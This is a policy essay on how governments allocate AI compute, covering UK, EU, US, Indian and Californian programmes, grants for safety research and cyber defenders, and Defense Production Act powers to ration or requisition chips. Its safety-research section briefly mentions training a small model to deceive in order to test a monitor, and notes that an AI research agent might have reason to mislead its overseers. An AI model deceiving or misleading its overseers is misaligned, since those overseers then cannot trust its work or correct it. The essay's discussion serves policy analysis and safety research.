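The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives free time on two public supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes. The Gateway route offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, Rapid Access offers small and medium-sized organisations up to 20,000, and AI Open Access offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million over six or twelve months. A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour, so a full Gateway award would run about five chips continuously for three months.

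Staff from the public research funder and the responsible ministry review Gateway applications. They look for novel uses of AI, useful outputs and a fit with government priorities, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. They then sort the applications into three tiers and draw lots when there isn't enough computing time for everyone, giving priority to people who have never used the service.

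For the larger awards, applicants judge one another's proposals. In the 2026 round of the *AI open access call* (2026), each applicant had to review up to five rival proposals, in pools arranged so that their marks could not affect their own ranking. The criteria were fit with the priority research areas, ambition, earlier use of GPUs, need for more of them, and plans for handling ethical problems. Officials made the final decision, again partly by lottery among the stronger proposals, and kept the right to pause any project for urgent national needs. Companies also had to cover part of their project's costs. Free compute could make up at most 70% of a small company's eligible costs for a feasibility study, so a company that received £70,000 of computing time had to spend at least £30,000 of its own money.

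The EU's AI Factories are public supercomputers with support staff and training attached, and their quickest application routes take only days. LUMI, the Finnish site, promises beginners access within two working days, first come, first served. Companies that want up to 50,000 GPU hours are promised a decision within four working days, while those that want more must apply by one of two deadlines each month. According to *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and other European countries buy and share supercomputers, an Industrial Innovation Group selects company projects, while scientists go through a separate peer review that takes about a month. The computing time is free, but users must acknowledge it in their publications and submit a final report.

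The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) works more like a broker, matching researchers with computing time, data and models from federal agencies and private companies. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024. GovExec (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies. Researchers and teachers at American institutions apply with a short proposal, and reviewers consider whether the team is ready and its computing request makes sense. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a blog post for grant applicants, describes a monthly allocation cycle.

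In September 2026 the foundation gave NAIRR a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Bruch (2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. This will pay for running the portal, training users and coordinating suppliers, so researchers will still depend on agencies and companies for chips.

India also relies on private companies' chips. IndiaAI, the government's AI mission, automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU hours. A committee decides on larger requests each month, based on proposals that set out the technical approach, expected impact and cost. According to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), a start-up needs official recognition and some experience in AI to qualify, and a researcher needs an h-index of at least five (at least five papers with five or more citations each) or an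 equivalent record.

Unlike British academics, Indian users pay for compute, but the government covers up to 40% of the cost, according to a ministerial answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. With the full subsidy, a user would pay 69 rupees an hour at the average tender price of 115 rupees. By February 2026 the Press Information Bureau was giving a price of 65 rupees, less than a dollar.

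California's CalCompute is still a plan, and researchers cannot yet apply to use it. SB 53 provides for a consortium to design a public cloud cluster, preferably within the University of California, and to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The work depends on the legislature funding it.

### How much the programmes have to give

India offers the most chips, more than 38,000, though many suit inference better than training. TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* reports 190 approved projects. NAIRR has supported more than 800 projects since 2024, according to the NSF. Dawn, the Cambridge machine that Zenith replaced in October 2026, had supported over 350 projects, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. The EU has selected 19 AI Factories, and the largest should each have around 25,000 advanced processors.

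Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful public machine, has 5,448 chips, each about as fast at AI arithmetic as an H100. Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was the largest private cluster in Epoch's 2025 data set, with about 200,000 chips in March 2025. Private clusters have grown since. The table treats every chip as an H100 running at the 40% utilisation assumed throughout.

| Allocation | GPU hours | Operations |
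|---|---|---|
| One full Gateway award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² |
| The largest possible Open Access award | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| The whole 2026 Open Access budget | 8 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 47.7 million | 6.8 × 10²⁵ |
| A 200,000-chip cluster for a year | 1.75 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

A single team that used the entire Open Access budget on one model would only just have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Isambard-AI would need about 18 months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which the private cluster could finish in about two weeks. So the British programme can support many experiments on small and medium-sized models, but a research group can't use it to train a frontier model and study what goes wrong during training.

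The British government wants twenty times as much AIRR capacity by 2030 and has already spent £36 million on a sixfold increase at Cambridge, as insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reports. The EU plans up to seven "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced processors each. Industry will build and run them, and EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains that public bodies will support them by buying access time in advance. This applies the reserved-share method on a very large scale. A guaranteed customer makes it easier for the operator to borrow, and the public gets capacity without running the site.

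Much of the gigafactories' headline budget is not yet committed. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives a ceiling of €10 billion in EU and national money, with the EU's share split into two phases. In the first phase, four projects could get up to €100 million each and three up to €200 million each. That comes to €1 billion, the sum that Stan (2026) describes as committed in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. Most of the rest would come from an EU budget that starts in 2028. Bidding closed on 12 November 2026, and EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners early in 2027. If the winners sign that year, their gigafactories should be running by mid-2029 at the latest.

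### The case for speeding up protection

Most of these programmes exist to help science and the economy. Differential technological development, which Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues set out in 2022, is another reason to allocate compute selectively, because the order in which technologies arrive affects the risk. A vaccine, for example, is worth far more if it arrives before an engineered virus than after it.

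Sastry and colleagues argue that controls on large clusters can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably can't prevent it, because the compute needed for that ability falls over time. A government can use the delay to direct the largest machines towards developing defences before the ability spreads.

How much extra compute helps defenders depends on how long controls keep working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today and that controls stop working once it takes 10²⁴. If training efficiency doubles every year, this hundredfold fall takes about 6.6 years. If it doubles every eight months, the fall takes about 4.4 years. A defence that needs five years to develop arrives in time in the first case and about seven months late in the second. If extra compute cuts development to four years, the defence arrives in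 time in the second case as well. Earlier protection may also be useful in the first case, for other reasons.

The grant also has to speed up the defence more than the danger. If the research brings both forward by a year, the world faces the same danger with the same protection, only a year earlier. Some threats may have no good technical defence, however much compute researchers get.

Public programmes don't follow this principle closely. The priority areas for AI Open Access were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. AI safety was not among them, and engineering biology can produce hazards as well as cures. The Gateway route includes resistance to adversarial attacks as one of many example topics. The UK asks applicants how they will manage ethical issues, but this affects how teams carry out their projects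 more than which projects get compute time. NAIRR came closer in 2024, when it sought work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI in its first call.

### Compute for safety research

Some governments fund safety research separately. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025, offers grants of up to £1 million for research on how to keep AI systems under control and make them do what people intend. Amazon's cloud division contributes computing credits, so the programme can give a team both money for staff and compute for experiments.

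Much safety research needs far less compute than a frontier training run. Researchers can retrain a modest open model to behave deceptively and test whether a monitor catches it, or study the internal workings of a model that someone else has already trained. A large award of time on Isambard-AI would be enough for many such experiments. But results on modest models may not carry over to the most capable ones, and only the companies that own those models can experiment on them without restrictions. Safety research on frontier models therefore depends heavily on how those companies divide their compute.

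OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety research in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on the control of AI systems much smarter than people. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI broke up the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. *Fortune*, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI never delivered the promised share and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

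Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the share of its compute going to safety could have shrunk, because the pledge covered a fifth of a fixed stock. If the company's compute grew tenfold, the same quantity would be only 2% of the total. Nobody outside the company could check whether it was keeping the pledge. A government could avoid both problems by making a subsidy conditional on a stated share of each quarter's chip-hours going to safety research and on access to the scheduling records. It would still have to decide which jobs counted as safety research, and the company would have an incentive to define it broadly.

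### Compute for defenders

People who defend computer networks often need a particular model more than chips. A hospital's security team can't train a model to find software flaws, and time on a public supercomputer wouldn't let the team run one whose weights a company keeps private. Credits for using that model, or access before its general release, would be more useful.

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected technology companies and maintainers of important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, and offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic made this decision itself, but a government could negotiate or pay for similar access. The voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409 already anticipates that developers will share new models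 with trusted partners first.

Early access helps only to the extent that defenders can fix the flaws they find. If a model found 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and the maintainers could fix 50 a week, four weeks of early access would let them fix 200. Paying for twice as many people to write and test fixes would raise that to 400, whereas doubling the maintainers' credits would help them find more flaws. Users also have to install the fixes, and attackers can study a published fix to learn about the flaw that remains on machines without it.

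Each additional trusted partner can protect more systems, but also makes the model's findings more likely to leak, and a list of known flaws is itself dangerous. Organisations whose software many others depend on are the easiest to justify including first.

### Does granted compute add anything?

A grant of computing time achieves little if the researcher would have found that time elsewhere. If 60 of every 100 hours a programme gives out replace hours that users would have bought, each additional hour costs the public two and a half times the reported cost per hour. The published figures don't show how common this is, because they mostly count projects, users and chips. NAIRR's total of 800, for example, counts projects whether or not they would have happened without its support.

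One of the UK's Open Access criteria rewards opportunities "that would not be possible without access to the AIRR". The next criterion is earlier use of GPUs, which favours people who have already found some elsewhere. This is a sensible precaution against waste. In an earlier competition for innovators, UKRI used a first month or a previous small award to test whether a project could use large amounts of compute. But to reach people who could not otherwise do the work, the programme has to accept a few failures among newcomers. The Gateway route partly does this by giving priority to first-time users.

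The lotteries are a better test of whether the compute makes a difference than any application form. When officials draw lots among proposals with similar ratings, the losers show roughly what the winners would have done without the award. Suppose 70% of winners and 45% of losers finish their projects within two years. The compute would then account for about 25 percentage points of the winners' completion rate, and the other 45 points would be projects that would have finished anyway. UKRI would have to track many winners and losers to make this comparison. Its 8 million Open Access hours could support 160 projects of the smallest size but only five of the largest, so the smaller and more frequent Gateway awards would suit this comparison better.

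Governments can attach conditions to the compute they grant, so that the public benefits even from work a company would have done anyway on private machines and might have kept to itself. In 2024 EuroHPC and its partners gave prizes that included supercomputer time to four start-ups, chosen from 94 proposals, and expected them to release their models under open, non-commercial licences or publish their findings (The Next Web (2024)). Open release would be the wrong condition, however, for work with dangerous uses.

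### Can anyone separate safety from capability?

Much safety research also makes AI more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop it as a way to teach systems what people want, and it later helped make ChatGPT a successful product. An official who funded it in 2017 purely as safety research would also have been funding work that made AI more useful.

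Officials can compare projects by how much they improve protection relative to general ability, which is easier than sorting them cleanly into safety and capability research. A test for detecting deception or a method for removing instructions on making pathogens will usually improve protection more than general ability. A more efficient way to train large models will usually do the reverse. Officials will misjudge some projects between these extremes, but a programme can still shift the balance towards protection if its assessors do somewhat better than chance and the money they steer would otherwise have gone mostly to capability work.

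If governments give safety projects free compute, applicants will describe ordinary reliability work as safety, and the label will become less reliable. Assessors could ask what a project would let a developer do that it can't do now, and who would want the result if nobody cared about safety. The second question also helps identify work that wouldn't happen without the grant, since a project with many commercial customers waiting for it has less need of a public subsidy.

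### Are people scarcer than chips?

Compute is useful only to people who know what to do with it. For the 2023 report *"The Main Resource is the Human"*, Musser and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed several hundred AI researchers, who named talent more often than compute as the main limit on their work. Training costs have risen a great deal since, so the balance may have changed for people who study large models.

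India's figures point the same way, with some ambiguity. In February 2026 the Takshashila Institution counted just over 300 users and 15,114 GPUs in use out of around 40,000. (IndiaAI's own portal has displayed only 197 users.) About six in ten GPUs were therefore idle while the government was looking to add another 25,000. A shortage of skilled people would explain this, but so would slow approvals, the explanation Takshashila favours.

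In *India's AI compute race*, Singh (2026) interviews practitioners who mention other obstacles. One consultant complains that leases end after seven days, which makes it risky to start a long job. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company linked to the Indian Institute of Science, says that nearly half of the mission's budget goes to compute and only a small part to data sets. A model for an Indian language with little written material online may need better text more than faster chips. Subbarao would also give safety researchers a basic allocation with very little paperwork, while Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY would concentrate the chips on a few strong teams.

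A shortage of people limits how much time extra compute can save. Suppose a four-year project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run. Doubling the compute would save one year, and no amount could save more than two, because people would still need two years to design experiments and interpret the results. If the project spent only a tenth of its time waiting, extra compute could save less than five months.

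AI agents may strengthen the case for compute grants. In August 2026 Anthropic was working with automated alignment researchers, AI systems that carry out parts of safety research themselves. If such systems can do useful work without much supervision, grants would provide research labour as well as computing power for experiments. People would still have to choose the questions and decide whether to trust the answers, and the results would be hardest to check where a model might have a reason to mislead its overseers. Academics would also need access to suitable agents. If the best models run only on their developers' servers, free hours on a public machine won't provide that access.

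### Would cash do better?

If teams are short of different things, the simplest answer is to give them money and let each decide how to spend it. Sastry and colleagues note that many economists favour cash over gifts in kind for this reason. A laboratory with enough chips could hire an engineer, and one with good staff could rent a cluster.

Whether compute or cash benefits a recipient more depends on what an hour of computing costs the government (*c*) and what it is worth to the recipient (*v*), both as shares of the market price. A million pounds spent on compute gives the recipient a benefit worth £*v*/*c* million, against £1 million from cash, so compute is better when *v* is greater than *c*. If the government can supply hours at 60% of the market price, a team that values them at 80% gets £1.33 million of benefit from each million spent, while a team that values them at 50% gets about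 £830,000 and would be better off with cash.

Governments may have a low *c* because they buy in bulk, as India did by tender. And *v* can be greater than 1 when suppliers have no capacity left to sell, or insist on long contracts that a university can't sign. Cash is least useful in a severe shortage, because if the number of chips is fixed in the short run, grants mainly help some buyers outbid others. Governments may also prefer to provide compute instead of cash for reasons outside the formula. Officials can meter computing time to check that it isn't used for something else, and they may want it used for a public purpose that the recipient doesn't value as much.

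Charging users part of the price helps reveal *v*. An Indian user who pays 60% of the cost must think the hour is worth at least that much, whereas a user who gets it free might value it at almost nothing. But fees favour people with money. A university group working on a defence that nobody can sell may have excellent uses for the compute but be unable to pay its share.

The Takshashila Institution argues for vouchers that work with any approved cloud provider. Users would avoid the queue for a single national system and could choose the hardware that suits them, but would have to release their models and data openly in return. Vouchers have much of the flexibility of cash, though they can't be used for salaries. They are probably the better choice when commercial capacity is plentiful, while a public machine is better when capacity is scarce or the data are too sensitive to leave public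 control. For safety research, the Alignment Project's combination of cash and compute seems better than either alone, since a small team may well lack both staff and chips.

### Joint laboratories and poorer countries

Some proposals would pool compute between countries. They are usually called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, whose members share equipment that few of them could afford alone. In one version, any large research project would get time on a shared cluster. In another, the international body would train frontier models itself, and in a third it would work only on safety. Supporters think such a body would have more legitimacy than a company to make decisions that affect everyone, and that it could stop between stages of its work if a member raised a safety concern.

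Sastry and colleagues think such a laboratory could also be useful between rivals, who could raise their contributions step by step as each saw the others do the same. The more a country put into the joint project, the less it would have left for a secret one of similar size. But they warn that concentrating so much power in one institution could be disastrous if an oppressive government gained control of it, and nobody has agreed on how to govern it. The idea remains a proposal. Eighteen member states have agreed to buy computing time jointly under the EU's gigafactory scheme, but this is a shared purchase from industry with no common research programme.

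Proposals for poorer countries are at a similarly early stage. Shipping chips to a country without reliable electricity, cooling water or trained operators would waste many of them, so Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving a share of existing capacity at subsidised rates while the country builds up its own. Groups of countries could also share a data centre. Placing chips in poorer countries can conflict with efforts to prevent smuggling, because a government with few inspectors will struggle to track valuable chips. But refusing to supply these countries would mostly hurt the poorest. Reserving time on machines elsewhere avoids the smuggling problem but leaves users dependent on a foreign provider that can cut them off.

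## Can a government requisition or ration compute?

In an emergency, a government may want computing time that somebody else has already booked. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. It originally let the president requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in the 1950s. Officials can still use the act to make a company serve the government before its other customers, at the normal price. They can also use it to decide who may have a scarce resource at all, though this power is much less tested.

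### What the Defense Production Act covers

Three of the Act's seven original titles remain, and *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes each of them. The last column of the table shows how they apply to compute.

| Title | What the government can do | What it could mean for compute |
|---|---|---|
| I: priorities and allocations | Put its own contracts first; control who gets materials, services and facilities | Taking over booked cloud time, or rationing chips |
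| III: financial incentives | Offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production | Paying for chip factories or power lines |
| VII: general provisions | Survey industries; arrange voluntary agreements between companies | Reports on training runs; cooperation between rival developers |

The reporting rules under Executive Order 14110 relied on the survey power in Title VII of the Defense Production Act. Title VII also allows voluntary agreements, which let competing companies work together on a defence problem. In June 2026, President Trump authorised the defence secretary to use these agreements to address munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

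Title I of the Defense Production Act contains two powers. The priority power changes the order in which a company serves its customers, so that the Pentagon, for example, gets its chips first and the company can rent out the rest as it likes. The allocation power lets the president decide who may have the chips. The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Priority in contracts and orders*, allows him to do this "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks national defence requires.

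The Commerce Department's regulation, *Part 700—Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, defines several allocation tools. With a set-aside, officials could make a cloud company keep 20,000 chips free for defence orders it hasn't yet received. With an allotment, they could limit the number of chips available for a particular use, such as generating video. With a directive, they could order the company to do something or to stop doing it.

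The government routinely uses its priority power, including for software and IT services, but it rarely uses allocation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, gives two examples of allocation, the rationing of copper and aluminium during the Korean War and the redirection of medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. He cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, who found that the government had barely used the power between those two emergencies. A court reviewing an order to ration AI chips would therefore have few precedents.

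Congress also narrowed the allocation power in 1953. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must now make two findings: first, that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and second, that the government couldn't otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. AI chips might well count as scarce when buyers are waiting months for them. The second finding would be harder to justify if the Pentagon needed only a few thousand chips and could get them with an ordinary priority order.

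### Is the Act in force?

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. Congress missed the 30 September 2025 deadline and revived the Act that November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A later extension ran to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then moved the date to 11 December. The law was signed in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

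The Act was therefore still in force at the start of December 2026, but was due to expire in less than two weeks. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported around then that lawmakers hadn't agreed on what would follow the spending law, though another stopgap seemed inevitable. That stopgap could extend the Act again, but only if Congress included an extension in it.

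If the Act lapsed, agencies couldn't issue new priority contracts or add a priority rating to existing ones. They could arguably still place new orders under priority contracts they had already awarded, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*. An agency that expected to need computing time could therefore sign an open-ended priority contract with a cloud company before the Act lapsed.

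A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until 2031 but allow the use of Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also limit control of a civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by August it had no companion bill in the Senate. The time limit would probably restrict chip rationing more than the emergency requirement would, because presidents often declare national emergencies.

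### An order for 20,000 chips

Suppose the Pentagon wants 20,000 H100s for 90 days from a cloud company that has 100,000, of which 90,000 are under contract to other customers. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, more than half the total for a 10²⁶-operation training run.

The Pentagon can place a rated order, which a company must fill before its ordinary orders. The Commerce Department runs the system but has delegated the power to issue these orders to several agencies, including the Pentagon. A rated order must support an approved programme, such as defence electronics. It also needs an authorised signature, a statement that it is a rated order and a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" is not enough). The regulation covers services as well as goods, so the Pentagon can order computing time without buying chips.

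Rated orders have two ranks. A DO order comes before all unrated orders, and a DX order comes before both DO and unrated orders. Neither displaces an order of the same rank that the company has already accepted. The result therefore depends on who has booked the 90,000 chips:

| Existing contracts | New DO order for 20,000 | New DX order for 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 unrated | Company must accept | Company must accept |
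| 85,000 DO, 5,000 unrated | Only 15,000 available, so company must refuse the date and offer a later one | Company must accept |
| 85,000 DX, 5,000 unrated | Only 15,000 available, so company must refuse the date and offer a later one | Same as for the DO order |

Under the 2014 version of the regulation, the company has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. The Commerce Department amended the regulation in July 2024, and the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR) lists further changes in July 2026, so a company that receives an order would need to check the current deadlines.

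A full order book is no excuse if the other orders are unrated or have a lower rating. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, the company may refuse a rated order in five cases, as long as it treats its customers alike:

- The buyer won't or can't meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The company doesn't supply the item or perform the service.
- The company has the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
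- The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself, unless the buyer is the US government.
- Filling the order would violate another Commerce Department rule or order under the same laws.

The own-use exception could matter a great deal for AI because some of the largest developers own their clusters. A developer that has never rented out its chips could refuse the Pentagon's order. If it had sold computing time in the past two years, it would have to accept rated orders up to the amount sold or the share of its capacity sold, whichever was greater. Renting out spare chips between training runs may therefore reduce a developer's protection.

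The company can't charge the Pentagon more than it would charge for a comparable unrated order. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the order would cost about $130 million.

### What happens to the displaced customers

A rated order takes precedence only as far as necessary to meet its delivery date, so the company would start with its 10,000 free chips. If all 90,000 contracted chips were on unrated orders, it would then have to take 10,000 of them, or one in nine, from other customers.

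The disruption depends heavily on how the company spreads the loss. If it took a ninth of every customer's chips, many training runs might have to stop while engineers reconfigured them for a smaller cluster. If it took all 10,000 chips from one customer, the others could carry on, but that customer might lose an entire project.

The displaced customers would probably get little compensation. One of the Act's few permanent sections protects a company from damages for complying with an order. A claim against the government would also be hard to win. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a buyer that lost a valuable steel contract when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output during the First World War. A customer's best protection may be its contract, if the cloud company has promised a refund or replacement capacity.

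The cloud company might be able to buy more servers instead of displacing anyone. Under eCFR's *Extension of priority ratings*, it must place rated orders with its suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the Pentagon's order. The server maker would then have to put this company ahead of its other customers, so a different cloud company might wait longer for its machines. Passing on the rating would do little to speed up fabrication in Taiwan, because American rated orders don't bind foreign companies abroad. The ninety days of use may also end before new servers could arrive.

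The maximum penalty for wilfully violating Title I is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. Renting out 20,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour brings in $10,000 in ten minutes, so the fine alone would do little to deter a company operating at that scale. Prison is a more serious threat to the executives who would have to refuse an order, and the government can also ask a court to compel compliance.

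### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The government has also threatened to use the Act to get an AI model on its own terms. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's conditions. Anthropic's contract prohibited using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but Hegseth wanted defence contracts to allow "any lawful use".

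Anthropic refused, and the deadline passed without an order under the Act. President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. That dispute concerns a different power, so it doesn't settle what the Pentagon could have demanded under the Act.

Rozenshtein, writing before the deadline, distinguished two demands the Pentagon could make. It could demand Claude as it was, without the contractual restrictions, or it could demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safety restrictions from the model itself. Whether each demand is legal depends largely on whether it is for an existing product or a new one, because it is unclear whether the Act lets the government compel a company to make something it doesn't already sell.

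In the first case, the government could argue that the model is identical and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it offers no one Claude without them. The regulation partly supports Anthropic, because a company may normally refuse an order for a service it doesn't provide or from a buyer who rejects its regular terms. But the Commerce Department can override those grounds for refusal, and the allocation power expressly lets the president set conditions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of that power arguably favours the government.

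A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology. Some agencies already believe they can make companies accept orders for products the companies don't ordinarily make, but Baker argues that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. Courts have also become sceptical of agencies that claim sweeping powers from ambiguous laws. Forcing a company to change a model could also raise a free speech problem if training is a form of expression, but that question is unsettled too.

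Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge ruled that the government was asking for authority that Congress had chosen not to give it. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which explicitly allows some compulsion, whereas the law in the Apple cases only filled gaps in courts' existing powers.

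Ordinary cloud time raises fewer of these problems because it is a standard product. The Pentagon's order for 20,000 chips would be more contentious if the company normally rented out no more than 2,000 on one network and would have to rebuild its data centre to connect the rest. A cloud company that prohibited weapons work in its terms of service could also argue, as Anthropic did, that the government wanted a service it didn't sell.

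A threat to requisition or ration compute can work even if the law is unclear, because many companies would rather negotiate than receive a formal order. A company that refuses a formal order risks criminal penalties, so its lawyers would probably advise it to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order.

### Controlling the electricity supply

The Trump administration's energy measures under the Act in 2026 have mainly used Title III. In March, an executive order authorised Energy Secretary Chris Wright to offer companies financial incentives to increase energy production. Among a series of presidential determinations in April, one named natural gas capacity as critical to national defence and another covered the electricity grid, including transformers and transmission lines. In September, another order gave similar authority to Interior Secretary Doug Burgum.

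Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $50 million for a project to add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia. The money comes from a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025. The added transmission capacity could carry enough power for 180,000 to 240,000 H100s and their supporting equipment if data centres got all of it. But other customers use the same grid, and the projects don't determine who gets chips.

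So these measures may relieve a shortage that limits compute, but they don't ration anything. Other laws come closer to rationing. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order power plants to keep running in an emergency. A 2025 Texas law provides for cutting power to new users of 75 megawatts or more, which could include large AI data centres, when the grid is about to fail.

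Electricity is a crude way to control compute. Cutting power to a building to stop a training run would also shut down other machines there, including any that hold a hospital's records. Many data centres also have backup generators, so a brief power cut might not affect the chips.

### Europe's crisis powers

The EU Chips Act, in force since September 2023, includes a power similar to the American rated order but with more conditions. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, must first declare a semiconductor crisis on a proposal from the European Commission. The Commission can then require certain chipmakers to prioritise orders for crisis-relevant products at a fair and reasonable price. Companies that comply are not liable for breaking their other contracts. The Commission can also collect information from chip companies and buy chips on behalf of member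 states that ask it to.

Priority orders bind only companies that have received a special status under the Act or agreed to the possibility of such orders in return for public support. Chipmakers know about the obligation before they accept the support, whereas an American company can receive a rated order without having asked the government for anything. The European penalty is higher, however, at up to 1.5% of a large company's daily turnover for each working day it fails to comply, or about €410,000 a day for a company with €10 billion in annual revenue.

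The EU Chips Act would do little for a European government that suddenly needed AI compute. It covers the production of chips, so the Commission couldn't use it to requisition time on a cloud company's existing machines. European factories also don't make chips as advanced as the H100. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, which received German state aid, is designed to supply mainly car makers and other industrial customers.

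### Chip quotas and a compute reserve

Requisitioning compute moves it from one user to another. Two ideas in the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues would instead limit how much reaches the market. A quota would cap the number of AI chips that manufacturers could produce each year. A government compute reserve would hold back part of the supply, for example half of all orders, and release it when officials thought it safe.

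The two could have very different effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that manufacturers make 10 million chips this year and would double their output every year:

| Year | Chips produced without a quota | Chips sold under a fixed quota | Chips released if a reserve keeps half | Total held in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| 2 | 20 million | 10 million | 10 million | 15 million |
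| 3 | 40 million | 10 million | 20 million | 35 million |
| 4 | 80 million | 10 million | 40 million | 75 million |

The quota gets tighter every year compared with what manufacturers could have sold, while the reserve only delays each level of supply by one year. The number of chips released from the reserve keeps doubling, so officials would have to release a smaller and smaller share to slow growth for longer. If better algorithms also halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, releasing half the chips would delay that ability by only about six months.

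A reserve is more flexible than a quota, since officials could release more chips for medical research or in a war. But by the fourth year in this example, they would have as many chips in storage as they had released since the policy began. A new government could put them all on the market and double the supply at once, causing the sudden jump that the reserve was supposed to prevent. Stored chips also lose value as better ones come out, so somebody would have to bear the loss on billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

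One problem is that a quota can steer chips only through their price. Another is that badly designed compute policies of any kind can harm the economy and concentrate power, as Sastry and colleagues warn. Both risks seem especially serious with quotas and reserves. Quotas would restrict harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and the officials in charge of a reserve could reward political allies or punish a company that had criticised them.

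The American government would have trouble introducing either policy under its existing emergency powers. A set-aside under the Defense Production Act resembles a small reserve, but it exists to keep capacity available for defence orders. Officials would have to persuade a court that slowing AI development also served national defence. They couldn't use the Act to order TSMC to make fewer chips in Taiwan, though they might try to control the distribution of chips that reached the United States.

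Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, is the best-known call to slow AI development in 2026. It calls for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Its main steps don't include a compute quota or reserve. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the general aim and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House later that month covers internal controls and outside auditors but doesn't limit chips.

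The Defense Production Act could still help companies coordinate. Competitors that agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law, but companies taking part in a Title VII voluntary agreement have a defence against such claims. The agreement would have to help provide for national defence, and the attorney general would normally have to approve the effort in advance, after consulting the Federal Trade Commission. The section that allows these agreements is exempt from the Act's expiry date, so companies could use it even if Congress let the rationing powers lapse.

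## Is it better to prevent forbidden AI development or to punish it afterwards?

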